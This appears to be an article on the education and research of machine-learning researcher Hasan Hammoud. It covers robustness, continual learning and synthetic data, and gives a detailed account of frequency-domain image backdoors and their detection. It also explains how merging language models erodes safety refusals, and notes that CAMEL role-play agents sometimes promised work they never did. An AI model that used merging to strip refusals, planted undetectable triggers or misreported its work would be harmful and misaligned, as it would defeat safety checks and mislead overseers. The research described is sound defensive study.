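# Hasan Abed Al Kader Hammoud: education, research and career

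## 2016 to 2022: engineering studies in Beirut and first papers on robustness

Hasan Abed Al Kader Hammoud is a machine-learning researcher who studied engineering in Beirut and did his doctoral work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. He has worked on models that stay reliable under tampering, models that keep learning as new data arrive, and the safety of language models. He is known in AI safety mainly for a 2024 paper on how combining several language models into one can damage their safety. According to his KAUST biography, he is currently a Member of Technical Staff at OpenAI. KAUST scheduled his dissertation defence for June 2026.

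A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones (the "loss"), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers fine-tune language models to answer requests and also train them for safety alignment, which in Hammoud's papers means the tendency to answer safely and to decline harmful requests. (Elsewhere, "alignment" often has a wider sense, that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended.) A reply that declines a harmful request is called a refusal. Safety alignment depends on the same weights as everything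 else the model does, so changing them for another purpose can weaken it.

### From Beirut to KAUST

Hammoud finished school in 2016 among Lebanon's top ten students in the official General Science exams and studied electrical and computer engineering at the American University of Beirut until 2020. According to KAUST's biography, he came first in his department with a grade average of 4 out of 4. The American University of Beirut lists him among its Distinguished Graduate Award winners for 2019–2020.

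He moved to KAUST in 2020 for his master's degree and doctorate, according to an older KAUST profile. There he joined the Image and Video Understanding Lab of Bernard Ghanem, who had earned a bachelor's degree at the same Beirut university in 2005. In a KAUST seminar notice, Ghanem divided the lab's work into three themes: understanding video, computer vision for self-driving cars and drones, and the foundations of deep learning, including robustness and interpretability. Hammoud's early papers mostly belong to the third theme. He also co-authored two NeurIPS papers on networks for 3D point clouds (sets of points in space describing an object or scene), ASSANet in 2021 and PointNeXt in 2022, according to his publication list on the site CSAuthors.

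### Decision boundaries and tropical geometry

Hammoud co-authored one paper from the lab before he had his Beirut degree. *On the Decision Boundaries of Deep Neural Networks* (Alfarra, Bibi et al., 2020), from February 2020, describes geometrically where a classifier switches from one answer to another. Motasem Alfarra and Adel Bibi share first authorship, and Hammoud is third of five authors, with KAUST as his affiliation. A student visit would explain the affiliation. KAUST (2019) had advertised internships in the lab for visiting students the previous June, and the lab's KAUST page invites them to apply. But neither of KAUST's biographies of Hammoud mentions a visit, so this is a guess.

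An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class and answers with the highest. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes tie at the top. Many networks use a simple operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the resulting function is piecewise linear: flat pieces joined at kinks. Tropical geometry handles functions like this well. It redefines arithmetic so that the "sum" of two numbers is the larger of them and the "product" is their ordinary sum. A tropical polynomial is then the largest of several linear functions,

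$$f(x)=\max_i\,(c_i + a_i\cdot x),$$

and the set of points where two or more of those functions tie for largest, which is to say the kinks, is its tropical hypersurface.

*Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already placed the decision boundary of a two-category network with a single output score inside such a hypersurface. Alfarra and colleagues extended the result to networks with a separate output for each class. For one hidden layer and two classes the argument is short. Each output is a difference of two tropical polynomials, $f_1=H_1-Q_1$ and $f_2=H_2-Q_2$. The boundary is where $f_1=f_2$, or, after rearranging, where $H_1+Q_2=H_2+Q_1$. Now define

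$$R=\max(H_1+Q_2,\;H_2+Q_1).$$

This is again a tropical polynomial, and its two halves are equal on the boundary, so the boundary lies within the hypersurface of $R$. The hypersurface is generally larger than the boundary, because $R$ also has kinks where the network's slope changes without changing the predicted class.

The other half of the theorem makes this usable. Every tropical polynomial has a matching polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the directions of its edges fix the directions of the hypersurface's pieces. For a network without bias terms (constants added in each layer), the polytope of $R$ is the convex hull of two zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments together. These segments come directly from the network's weights, so one can change the weights and see how the polytope that constrains the boundary changes.

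Alfarra and colleagues used this for pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing weights. They looked for weights whose removal would leave the polytope nearly unchanged, and could prune 90% of the weights in two well-known image networks, AlexNet and VGG16, with only a marginal loss of accuracy. Both are much deeper than the network in the theorem, so this is evidence that the polytope is a good practical guide, not that the theorem applies to these networks as a whole. The paper also touches on robustness, using the polytope to construct small input changes that alter a network's answer.

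Bibi included the result in a doctoral defence at KAUST that March, according to KAUST's abstract for *Understanding a Block of Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Other researchers have since built tropical operations into the network itself. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with a tropical layer. The equations of certain polytopes define the pieces of the classifier's decision boundary.

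### Does robustness survive a change of data?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible while staying within a size limit $\epsilon$. The experiments below use $\epsilon = 2/255$, so no pixel value may change by more than 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate such images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly.

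Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can occur without an attacker, as when a hospital adopts a classifier trained on images from other hospitals. Researchers had mostly tested adversarial robustness on images from the same source as the training images. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) combined the two problems in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, which examines whether a classifier that resists attack on familiar kinds of image also does so on an unfamiliar kind. Hammoud shares first authorship with Kumail Alhamoud, then a master's student in the same lab, who went on to a doctorate at MIT. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2023.

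They used four standard data sets in which the same classes appear in several domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on all domains but one and tested it on the remaining domain without fine-tuning. They compared ordinary training with two forms of adversarial training. The simpler form, PGD augmentation, gives clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. The stronger form, TRADES, adds a penalty when a small perturbation changes the network's output. For a realistic case, they used a fifth data set, Camelyon17, training on tissue images from four hospitals to detect tumours and testing on images from another hospital. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated runs. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks.

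| Data and training method | Clean, known domains | Clean, unseen domain | Attacked, known domains | Attacked, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ordinary | 94.7 | 80.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| PACS, PGD | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| PACS, TRADES | 91.2 | 72.3 | 79.9 | 58.0 |
| TerraIncognita, ordinary | 86.7 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TerraIncognita, PGD | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| TerraIncognita, TRADES | 69.8 | 25.3 | 58.6 | 5.5 |
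| Camelyon17, ordinary | 97.5 | 93.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Camelyon17, PGD | 95.3 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |
| Camelyon17, TRADES | 93.6 | 90.5 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

On PACS and the hospital images, much of the robustness carries over to unseen domains. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalizes to unseen domains, and that models that are more robust in the training domains are also more robust in unseen ones. The second claim holds in the averages for every collection they tested, though on PACS the gap between the two adversarial methods in the unseen domain is about the size of the variation between runs. The first claim fits poorly with the results on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps, where accuracy under attack falls from 53% in the training locations to 4% in the unseen one. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy in the unseen location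 by nearly 17 points.

The paper's more surprising finding is that adversarially trained networks did worse on clean images from new domains in most of these experiments. Earlier studies had found that such networks make better starting points for new tasks, which suggested they might also do better on new domains. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning. The earlier studies trained the networks further on some data from the new task, and these experiments did not.

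Adversarial training offers no guarantee, since a better attack may always turn up. So the paper also tests randomized smoothing, a method that does give one. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent answer. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$ under noise of size $\sigma$, then no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

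can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. On PACS the average guaranteed radius against pixel changes shrank by only about 6% in unseen domains. Across hospitals the drop was four times what it had been on PACS, and Alhamoud and colleagues called that concerning, because medical images pick up noise from many sources.

They also tried to predict the loss in advance using a standard measure of how similar two sets of images are, but it did not work. Photographs were the furthest from the other PACS domains on that measure, yet the guarantees held up best on them and were slightly larger than on the training domains. This suggests that a hospital could not predict how robust a classifier will be on its images by measuring how similar they are to the training images.

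### Backdoors and a detector for them

Unlike an adversarial example, which fools a network that was trained honestly, a backdoor is planted during training. An attacker slips altered examples into the training data, and the finished model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. It then gives the answer the attacker wants. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because the test images contain no trigger. Hammoud's "Check Your Other Door!", which appeared in 2021 and at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2022, showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an image's frequencies, where defences that inspect its pixels may fail to find it.

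The detector that followed works on those frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness across the whole picture to fine detail, and the frequencies are the rates at which the waves repeat. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) starts from the observation that a backdoored network relies on different frequencies when the trigger is present. Hammoud is the first author, followed by Bibi (by then at the University of Oxford), Philip Torr and Ghanem.

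For each image, the detector computes how much a small change in each frequency would affect the winning class's score, and marks the 5,000 most influential frequencies. It pools the marks into a coarse map and measures how far this map is from the average map of 32 clean images. It uses another 128 clean images to estimate how much that distance normally varies, and flags a new image if its distance is too unusual. The defender needs access to the network's internals and 160 images known to be clean, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

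Hammoud and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean images. It caught 99.25% of the images poisoned by the attack from "Check Your Other Door!" and wrongly flagged 1.56% of clean ones. It caught every image poisoned by a second frequency attack, FTrojan, and 90% of those poisoned by a third, FIBA, with 5.3% false alarms. FIBA is harder to detect because it alters low frequencies, which clean networks also use.

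The detector also caught 96.6% of images from BadNet, which stamps a small patch on the picture, and 84.5% from SIG, which overlays a wave pattern. It missed most images from two other pixel-based attacks, catching 9.1% from Blend, which mixes a faint second image into the first, and 2.3% from WaNet, which warps the picture slightly. The false-alarm rate for WaNet was 1.95%, so the detector flagged WaNet images barely more often than clean ones.

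If one image in a thousand carried a trigger, then even at the good rates for the "Check Your Other Door!" attack, the detector would raise about sixteen false alarms for every poisoned image it caught. All seven attacks also predated the detector, so these rates don't measure how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it and chose a trigger to match the frequencies a clean network already uses. FIBA, which partly does this by accident, had the lowest detection rate of the three frequency attacks.

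## 2023 to early 2024: continual learning on a budget, web data and synthetic data

Hammoud's papers from 2023 mostly deal with the problem that new data keep appearing after a model has been trained. For example, shops add products, and people upload photographs of things a classifier has never seen. Retraining the model from scratch each time is expensive. Continual learning instead updates the model as new data arrive. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Old and new classes share the same weights, so training on the new ones can overwrite what the model had learned about the old ones.

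The standard remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the training on new ones. Researchers had usually allowed only a small store of old examples, because storage costs money and privacy rules may forbid keeping data. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) pointed out that storing all of CLEAR, a well-known dataset for such experiments, costs about six cents a month, while training one method on it once costs about $100, so computation is the real constraint. They also argued that deleting images does little for privacy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct them from the trained weights. The privacy argument is weaker, since a hospital legally required to delete scans must do so either way.

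This work came out of a collaboration with the University of Oxford. Adel Bibi, Hammoud's co-author since the tropical geometry paper, was now there, as was Philip Torr. Both co-authored all of the image papers below with Ghanem. Ameya Prabhu, another Oxford researcher, shared first authorship with Hammoud on three continual learning papers, and a coin flip decided the order of their names each time. Hammoud also interned at Oxford. His KAUST biography lists the internship without dates, but a footnote in a November 2023 paper credits the work to it, so it had begun by then.

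### Simple replay on a computing budget

Prabhu and Hammoud's budget experiments let every method store all the data but limited how much it could train. In the ImageNet experiments, the network had already been trained on 1,000 classes and had to learn 1,000 more over 20 steps. Each step added 60,000 images to the initial 1.2 million in storage and allowed 400 updates of 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images in total. By the fifth step, storage held 1.5 million images, so the model could revisit about 40% of its data. A second collection, Continual Google Landmarks, supplied landmark photographs in upload order, with 29,000 photographs and a budget of 100 updates per step.

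The baseline was plain replay, which draws stored images evenly across the classes and trains on them in the usual way. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with three families of more elaborate methods. Distillation also trains the updated model to reproduce the outputs of its earlier self. Selective sampling tries to pick the stored images most worth revisiting. Last-layer corrections adjust the network's final layer, on the theory that uneven weights there cause much of the forgetting. Distillation runs both the earlier and the new model, so under an equal budget it got only two-thirds as many updates as plain replay, while the sampling methods that needed more computation got half as many.

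The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of plain replay and of one of the best distillation methods.

| Data stream | Plain replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new images in random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet, new images class by class | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Landmarks, in order of upload | 35.7 | 26.4 |

Distillation seems to have brought no benefit on ImageNet, where the difference is about one point, and it clearly hurt performance on landmarks. Computationally heavy sampling methods also did clearly worse than simple ones. Some last-layer corrections did better than plain replay in the first few steps, but replay caught up.

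Prabhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the lost updates, and they tested this by changing the budget. On landmarks, distillation finished 11.4 points behind plain replay with 40 updates per step, but only 3.9 points behind with 400, enough for roughly one pass through all stored data at every step. Keeping all the old data probably matters too, because distillation preserves old knowledge, which is most useful when the old data are gone. Even on the original ImageNet classes, plain replay forgot no more than distillation. The result therefore doesn't show that distillation is useless for someone who has to delete old data.

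A better starting network made much more difference. Prabhu and colleagues tried training only the last layer, which takes so little compute that they could make three times as many updates. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, this scored 23.7 points lower than training the whole network. The gap shrank to 9.5 points with a network that had also learned from a billion Instagram images. Training only the last layer of that network beat training all of the ImageNet-only network by 8 points on average.

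A companion paper, *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), on which Hammoud was fifth of eight authors, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. In this test, new images keep arriving during training, so a slow method misses those that arrive before it finishes. All the methods tested did worse than simple replay. The two papers share several authors and appeared at the same conference, so this is not independent confirmation.

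### How a classifier can score well without seeing the images

In online continual learning, a model predicts the labels of a few samples, then trains on the correct labels before moving on to the next few. Researchers often measured how well a model adapts by its online accuracy, the share of the very next samples it labels correctly. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can have high online accuracy without adapting well.

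Suppose a stream has 100 classes. At each step the label stays the same with probability 0.9, and otherwise a new one comes up at random from all 100. A program that ignores the images and copies the last label is right $k$ steps later if the label has never been redrawn, or if the latest redraw happened to give the same class again:

$$P(k)=0.9^k+\frac{1-0.9^k}{100}.$$

The program's accuracy is about 90% one step ahead but only about 1.5% fifty steps ahead, hardly better than the 1% that random guessing would get. The program has learned nothing about images, and its high score comes entirely from the repetition.

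Real streams behaved like this. On the landmark photographs, which have 10,788 classes, copying the last label was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, a stream of 39 million Flickr photographs sorted into about 700 places, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time, compared with 2% for the random baseline. This is probably because people upload several pictures of the same place together.

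Hammoud and colleagues then showed that a neural network can exploit the same pattern. They built a deliberately bad method, OverAdapt, which trains only the last layer and only on the newest samples. It reached 82% online accuracy on landmarks, more than 30 points above the best published method they compared it with. The finished model scored 5% when they tested it on the whole history of the stream. A network trained on samples from the entire past scored 34% online and 42% on the history.

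Their replacement is near-future accuracy, which tests the model slightly later in the stream, beyond the reach of label repetition. If $f_t$ is the model after step $t$, the score over $T$ steps with a shift of $S$ samples is

$$A_S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{f_t(x_{t+1+S})=y_{t+1+S}\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Setting $S=0$ gives online accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues chose the smallest shift at which the label-copying program does no better than chance, because over a longer gap the data themselves may change. That came to 256 samples for landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC.

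The new score reversed the ranking. OverAdapt lost about 70 points on landmarks, while the networks trained on samples from the whole past scored about the same as before and were now well ahead. Among five methods that replayed old data, the best depended on the budget. With ten updates per step on landmarks, CosineFC had the highest near-future accuracy, at 38%. It is one of the last-layer corrections that had brought no consistent gain in the budget paper. With one update per step, the two simplest methods led. The better of them, at 29%, compares each new image with stored ones and copies the label of the closest matches, without training a network.

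Repeated labels are a real feature of these streams, but OverAdapt can use them only if someone supplies the correct label of each photograph just before the next one arrives. Few services that need a classifier get labels that quickly. Hammoud and colleagues also concluded that remembering the past helps a model adapt to the future. Their results fit that conclusion, though they come from a handful of methods on two streams.

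### Class names and the open web

Both papers assume that someone labels the new images. For CLEAR10, a smaller version of CLEAR, labelling 30,000 images had cost $4,500 and taken more than a day. In *From Categories to Classifiers* (2023), the paper from the Oxford internship, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues asked what a model could do with only the names of the new classes.

Their program sends each name to four image search engines, adding a word to clarify the meaning. "Snapdragon" alone may bring up computer chips, so the query becomes "snapdragon flower". The program downloads the results without anyone checking them, runs them through a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, and trains a small classifier on the output.

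When the whole list of classes was available from the start, training on web data often beat training on hand-labelled data. Accuracy on aircraft models rose from 46.0% to 65.5%, and on flowers from 80.3% to 87.1%. Most of the gain came from the size of the web collections, which were 15 to 50 times larger. When Prabhu and colleagues kept only the top 20 results per engine for each class, the web data did worse than the hand-labelled data on all five datasets. Removing duplicates and suspect images made no difference.

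The advantage of web data disappeared in continual learning, where the budget was tighter and the web collections were only two to three times larger than the labelled ones. The web-trained classifier scored 38.7% on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, compared with 43.2% for the classifier trained on labelled data. It also scored lower on PACS (80.8% against 82.8%) and CLEAR10 (65.3% against 70.0%). However, each experiment took less than an hour and cost less than $15.

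Some of the remaining errors come from differences between the web images and the datasets. A web search for "sketch" returns careful line drawings, while the sketches in PACS are quick doodles. The bus pictures in CLEAR10 mostly show the inside of a bus, while the web pictures show the outside. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that the bus mismatch alone lowered the score by 10 points, since buses are one of only ten classes.

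They also built their own dataset, EvoTrends, which covers 39 products that became popular between 2000 and 2020, from the PlayStation 2 to face masks. Their classifier scored 69.0%, against 62.9% for CLIP, a general image-text model that had no extra training on these products. With half the computing budget, it scored 57.7%, below CLIP. The test images also came from the web, which favours a classifier trained on search results. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to fields such as medicine, because few images in them are public.

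### More images or closer images

Web data performed better when there was much more of it, but less well when its images differed from the test images. *On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning* (Hammoud, Das and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer vision conference ECCV, studied that trade-off directly. Hammoud was first author and contributed equally with Tuhin Das and Fabio Pizzati, both of Oxford.

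Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. Typically, a program crops or recolours an image to make two altered copies and trains the network to represent both similarly. Researchers then fix the network's weights and train a simple classifier on top for a particular task. Networks trained on larger collections had also been trained for longer, so it was unclear which of the two helped. Hammoud and colleagues held constant the total number of images a network processes, $C=N\cdot E$, where $N$ is the number of different images and $E$ the number of passes through them. By "diversity" they mean $N/C$, the share of processed images that are new to the network, not how varied the images look.

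A larger set of relevant images improved results with all seven training methods that Hammoud and colleagues tried. With the widely used SimCLR method, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 38% to 59% when the network trained on 50,000 different images instead of 5,000, using the same total compute. But when the researchers added 65,000 pictures of other classes to 65,000 ImageNet pictures of 100 classes, accuracy on the original 100 fell by about a point. The result was similar whether the added pictures came from ImageNet, the web or an image generator. Web pictures of the original classes worked almost as well as more ImageNet pictures.

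In the largest test, every network processed 98 million images, counting repeats. One processed 98 million Flickr photographs from the YFCC100M collection once each, while others processed all or part of ImageNet repeatedly. The figures are percentages of correct answers for a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR.

| Target task | 128,000 ImageNet images | 1.28 million ImageNet images | 98 million Flickr images |
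|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.9 | 64.5 | 57.3 |
| Cars | 43.0 | 46.4 | 37.2 |
| Flowers | 82.3 | 84.6 | 76.6 |
| Pets | 73.9 | 79.5 | 58.9 |
| Food | 59.9 | 68.0 | 62.1 |
| Places | 45.4 | 48.8 | 50.1 |

On cars, flowers and pets, even a tenth of ImageNet gave better results than a collection of Flickr photographs more than 700 times its size. The Flickr photographs did better only on places. By two standard measures of similarity between collections, they were also closer than ImageNet to the places task and further from all the others, so the more similar collection gave better results every time. In the 2022 robustness paper, such a measure had failed to predict how well guarantees would carry over.

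Hammoud and colleagues conclude that even extreme diversity cannot overcome distribution shift under a fixed budget. The fixed budget matters because tripling it on ImageNet raised the accuracy of another method, MoCoV3, from 65.9% to 71.4%. These networks had therefore not finished learning, and a network that sees every picture once may have the most to gain from longer training. At the original budget, however, performance levelled off as the share of Flickr photographs used rose from 0.1% to 100%, which suggests that adding more photographs would not have helped.

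An earlier study, *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), had found that a large, mixed collection can be worse than a small, uniform one. Later results from other fields mostly agree. In surgical video, *Exploring the Effect of Dataset Diversity in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports gains of 9.5% to 36.8% over ImageNet from pretraining on the same kind of operation. Adding other operations also helped, perhaps because operations resemble one another more than ImageNet classes do, but the further gain was only 2.5% to 5.2%. In satellite positioning, *Opportunities of Self Supervised Learning for GNSS* (2026) reports that more diverse pretraining data helped when conditions changed slightly but made almost no difference when they changed a lot. Under large changes, more varied fine-tuning data helped most.

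### Generated pictures and conversations

Synthetic data offer a way to choose what a model learns from. In *SynthCLIP*, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) trained an image-text model using only synthetic images and captions. Hammoud and Hani Itani, also at KAUST, contributed equally. The model has the same design as CLIP, with one network for images and one for text. Training makes the networks' outputs more similar for an image and its own caption and less similar for mismatched pairs. Hammoud also used synthetic data for safety training later in 2024.

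The process starts from a list of 500,000 concepts. The language model Mistral 7B writes captions of at most 15 words about each one. A filter then evens out how often the concepts occur, since a caption about a bird often also mentions a tree. Stable Diffusion generates an image for each remaining caption. At 0.9 seconds per image, the full set of 30 million would take the team's 48 graphics processors about six and a half days.

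Synthetic pairs did worse than the same number of real ones, by 5.6% overall at 3 million pairs and 15.0% at 8.8 million. Hammoud and colleagues closed the gap by generating more synthetic pairs.

| Test | 8.8 million real pairs | 8.8 million synthetic | 30 million synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying from a few examples | 84.9 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 71.7 | 68.0 | 77.1 |
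| ImageNet without examples | 33.6 | 18.5 | 30.5 |
| Overall, relative to real data | – | −15.0% | +0.2% |

It therefore took about 3.4 times as many synthetic pairs to match the real ones on average, and the model trained on them still trailed on ImageNet. The generated images seem to be weaker than the generated captions. When Hammoud and colleagues kept real photographs and replaced only the captions with generated ones, matching captions to images improved by 19.5%. Generated images with real captions helped much less. The best results came from combining real and synthetic data. After ten passes of fine-tuning on the 8.8 million real pairs, the synthetic-data model scored 9.3% higher than the model trained on real pairs alone. Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues (2025) later reported the same pattern for self-supervised learning in *MixDiff*, where purely synthetic training fell short and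 a mixture did better.

Hammoud and colleagues suggest that controlling the concept list could keep offensive material out of the training data. They did not try this, though a language model flagged 3.15% of their concepts as unsafe. Filtering the list would also leave the generators unchanged, and they were trained on human-made data.

A year earlier, *CAMEL* had generated conversations instead of pictures. Guohao Li, Hammoud and Itani contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2023. A person supplies a rough idea, such as a program that trades shares, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. One language model makes the task more specific. A second, playing the trader, gives instructions one at a time, and a third, playing the programmer, carries them out until the trader declares the task finished. For large-scale use, a language model also invents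 the roles and tasks. Fifty roles on each side and ten tasks per pair gave 25,000 conversations.

The conversations often went wrong. The assistant would start giving orders, repeat its instructions back or promise work it never did, and some pairs thanked each other over and over. Li and colleagues wrote rules against these failures into the opening prompts and capped conversations at 40 messages.

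In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, human raters preferred CAMEL's solution 76.3% of the time and a single answer from the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10.4% of the time. The comparison favors CAMEL because GPT-4, a stronger model, first condensed each conversation into a final solution, which may account for some of the improvement. The conversations were also useful as training data. After fine-tuning on CAMEL's datasets, LLaMA-7B, a small open model, solved 14.0% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, up from 10.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 69.4% of the same problems.

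Li and colleagues told the assistant to decline instructions it could not carry out for moral or legal reasons. They used the same set-up to produce a "Misalignment" collection, which simulates malicious uses of such agents.

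## 2024: the Samsung internship and the paper on merging language models

Hammoud next used synthetic data to protect the safety of language models, during an internship at Samsung R&D Institute UK. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) examined how model merging, which combines the weights of several language models into one, affects safety. They posted the first version in June 2024, and the paper appeared that November in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

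Hammoud is the first of seven authors. The second, Umberto Michieli, and the last, Mete Ozay, worked at Samsung. The other four, Pizzati, Torr, Bibi and Ghanem, had written with Hammoud before. According to his website, Michieli leads Samsung Research UK's projects on personalized AI that runs on the user's device, and had written several papers with Ozay on continual learning. Merging is useful for such devices because they have little storage. In *K-Merge*, Bohdal and Ozay later described a phone that receives new skills as small add-on modules but has room for only a few. When the space runs out, their method merges each new module into the most similar one on the phone.

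### How merging works

Anyone can download a language model fine-tuned for biology and another fine-tuned for mathematics. Merging them gives a single model with skills from both, without new training. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that public sites now host tens of thousands of merged models.

One model serves as the base. Subtracting its weights from those of an expert model gives the expert's task vector, $\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_{\text{base}}$. The merged model is then

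$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_t \lambda_t\,\tau_t,$$

where the task weight $\lambda_t$ sets how much of each expert's task vector goes into the merge.

Suppose a model had only two weights, one for refusal and one for expertise. A cautious base model has the values (0.8, 0.2), and a less cautious expert has (0.2, 0.9). The task vector is (−0.6, 0.7), and a task weight of 0.5 gives

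$$(0.8,\,0.2)+0.5\,(-0.6,\,0.7)=(0.5,\,0.55).$$

A developer who tests only for expertise will keep raising the task weight. At a weight of 1, the merged model is identical to the expert, and refusal has fallen to 0.2. In real models, both qualities are spread over billions of parameters, so nobody can read them off directly, but a developer who never tests for refusal can lose it in the same way.

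Practical methods are also designed to keep the experts' changes from interfering with one another. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector and, where experts change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, and DARE-TIES combines the two methods. SLERP, which works only for two models, interpolates between their weights along an arc instead of a straight line. All of these methods still require someone to choose the task weights.

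### Treating safety as one more skill

The simplest way to choose the task weights is a grid search, which builds a merged model for every combination on a fixed list and keeps the one with the best test results. Two existing methods, EvoMM and LM-Cocktail, set the weights automatically from example questions and answers. Hammoud and colleagues reasoned that if safety is one more skill, the examples should include refusals.

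To collect the refusals, they had an "uncensored" language model, one without the usual safety training, write unsafe questions on 14 topics. Every model in the pool responded to each question. LLaMA-Guard-2, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, identified the refusals, and the program kept one per question at random. If no model refused, the program discarded the question.

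The expert models generated the rest of the data. A biology model, for instance, received three sample questions from existing tests, generated new ones and then answered them. Each of the two sets contained 1,000 questions with answers. The process therefore used no outside datasets apart from the sample questions, though Hammoud and colleagues note that public data would also work.

EvoMM finds task weights by evolutionary search. It tries a small batch of random settings, builds a merged model from each and scores them all. The next batch stays close to the best setting so far, and the search repeats this for 100 steps. In the safety-aware version, the search looks for the lowest value of

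$$L_{\text{safety}}+\alpha L_{\text{expert}},$$

where each term is high when the merged model gives the stored answers a low probability. Hammoud and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3. One merge took about 45 minutes on four A100 graphics processors.

LM-Cocktail is cheaper because it never tests a merged model. It measures the average loss $\ell_t$ of each original model on the examples and converts the losses into shares with a softmax function:

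$$\lambda_t=\frac{e^{-\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{-\ell_s}}.$$

Two models with losses of 1 and 2 would get shares of 73% and 27%. The method then averages the models' full weights in those proportions, without using task vectors. If the examples include refusals, a model that tends to comply with unsafe requests has a higher loss and gets a smaller share.

### What happened to safety

Hammoud and colleagues used five models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Mistral and LLaMA were general-purpose models with safety training. OpenBioLLM specialized in biology, MAmmoTH in science and mathematics, and WizardMath in mathematics. Each merged model answered 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The alignment score is the percentage of replies that LLaMA-Guard-2 marked as safe.

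The table shows the scores for merges made with DARE-TIES. "Domain data" means the experts' questions and answers.

| Models merged | Original models | Grid search | EvoMM, domain data only | EvoMM, domain and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |

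Adding the refusals raised the score in every row, by 16 points for the LLaMA pair and nearly 33 for the three-model merge. The merged models lost almost no expertise. The LLaMA pair answered 73.8% of biology questions correctly with or without the safety data, more than either original model. The three-model merge gained 2.6 points on a science test and lost 0.3 on a common-sense one.

LM-Cocktail gained much less from the safety data. Its score rose from 92.6 to 94.1 for the LLaMA pair and from 62.3 to 65.3 for the three models. Hammoud and colleagues attribute EvoMM's larger gains with three models to its greater flexibility.

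When EvoMM used only domain data, the three-model merge scored 48.3, well below its worst parent at 65.0. The merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH also scored lower than MAmmoTH. A public merge of seven models, which users had downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024, scored 53.0, although its parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0.

The two-number example can't explain this drop, because in it, with one expert and a task weight between 0 and 1, refusal always stays between the values of the two parents. Hammoud and colleagues don't explain the drop either. A plausible reason is that refusal depends on many weights working together, so mixing two sets of weights that each work can produce a set that doesn't.

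### How strong the evidence is

The subtitle overstates these results. The LLaMA pair included a model that gave unsafe replies to more than half the prompts, yet the merge found by grid search scored 89.3, and LM-Cocktail without safety data reached 92.6. A bad model lowered the score, but how much depended heavily on how the researchers chose the task weights.
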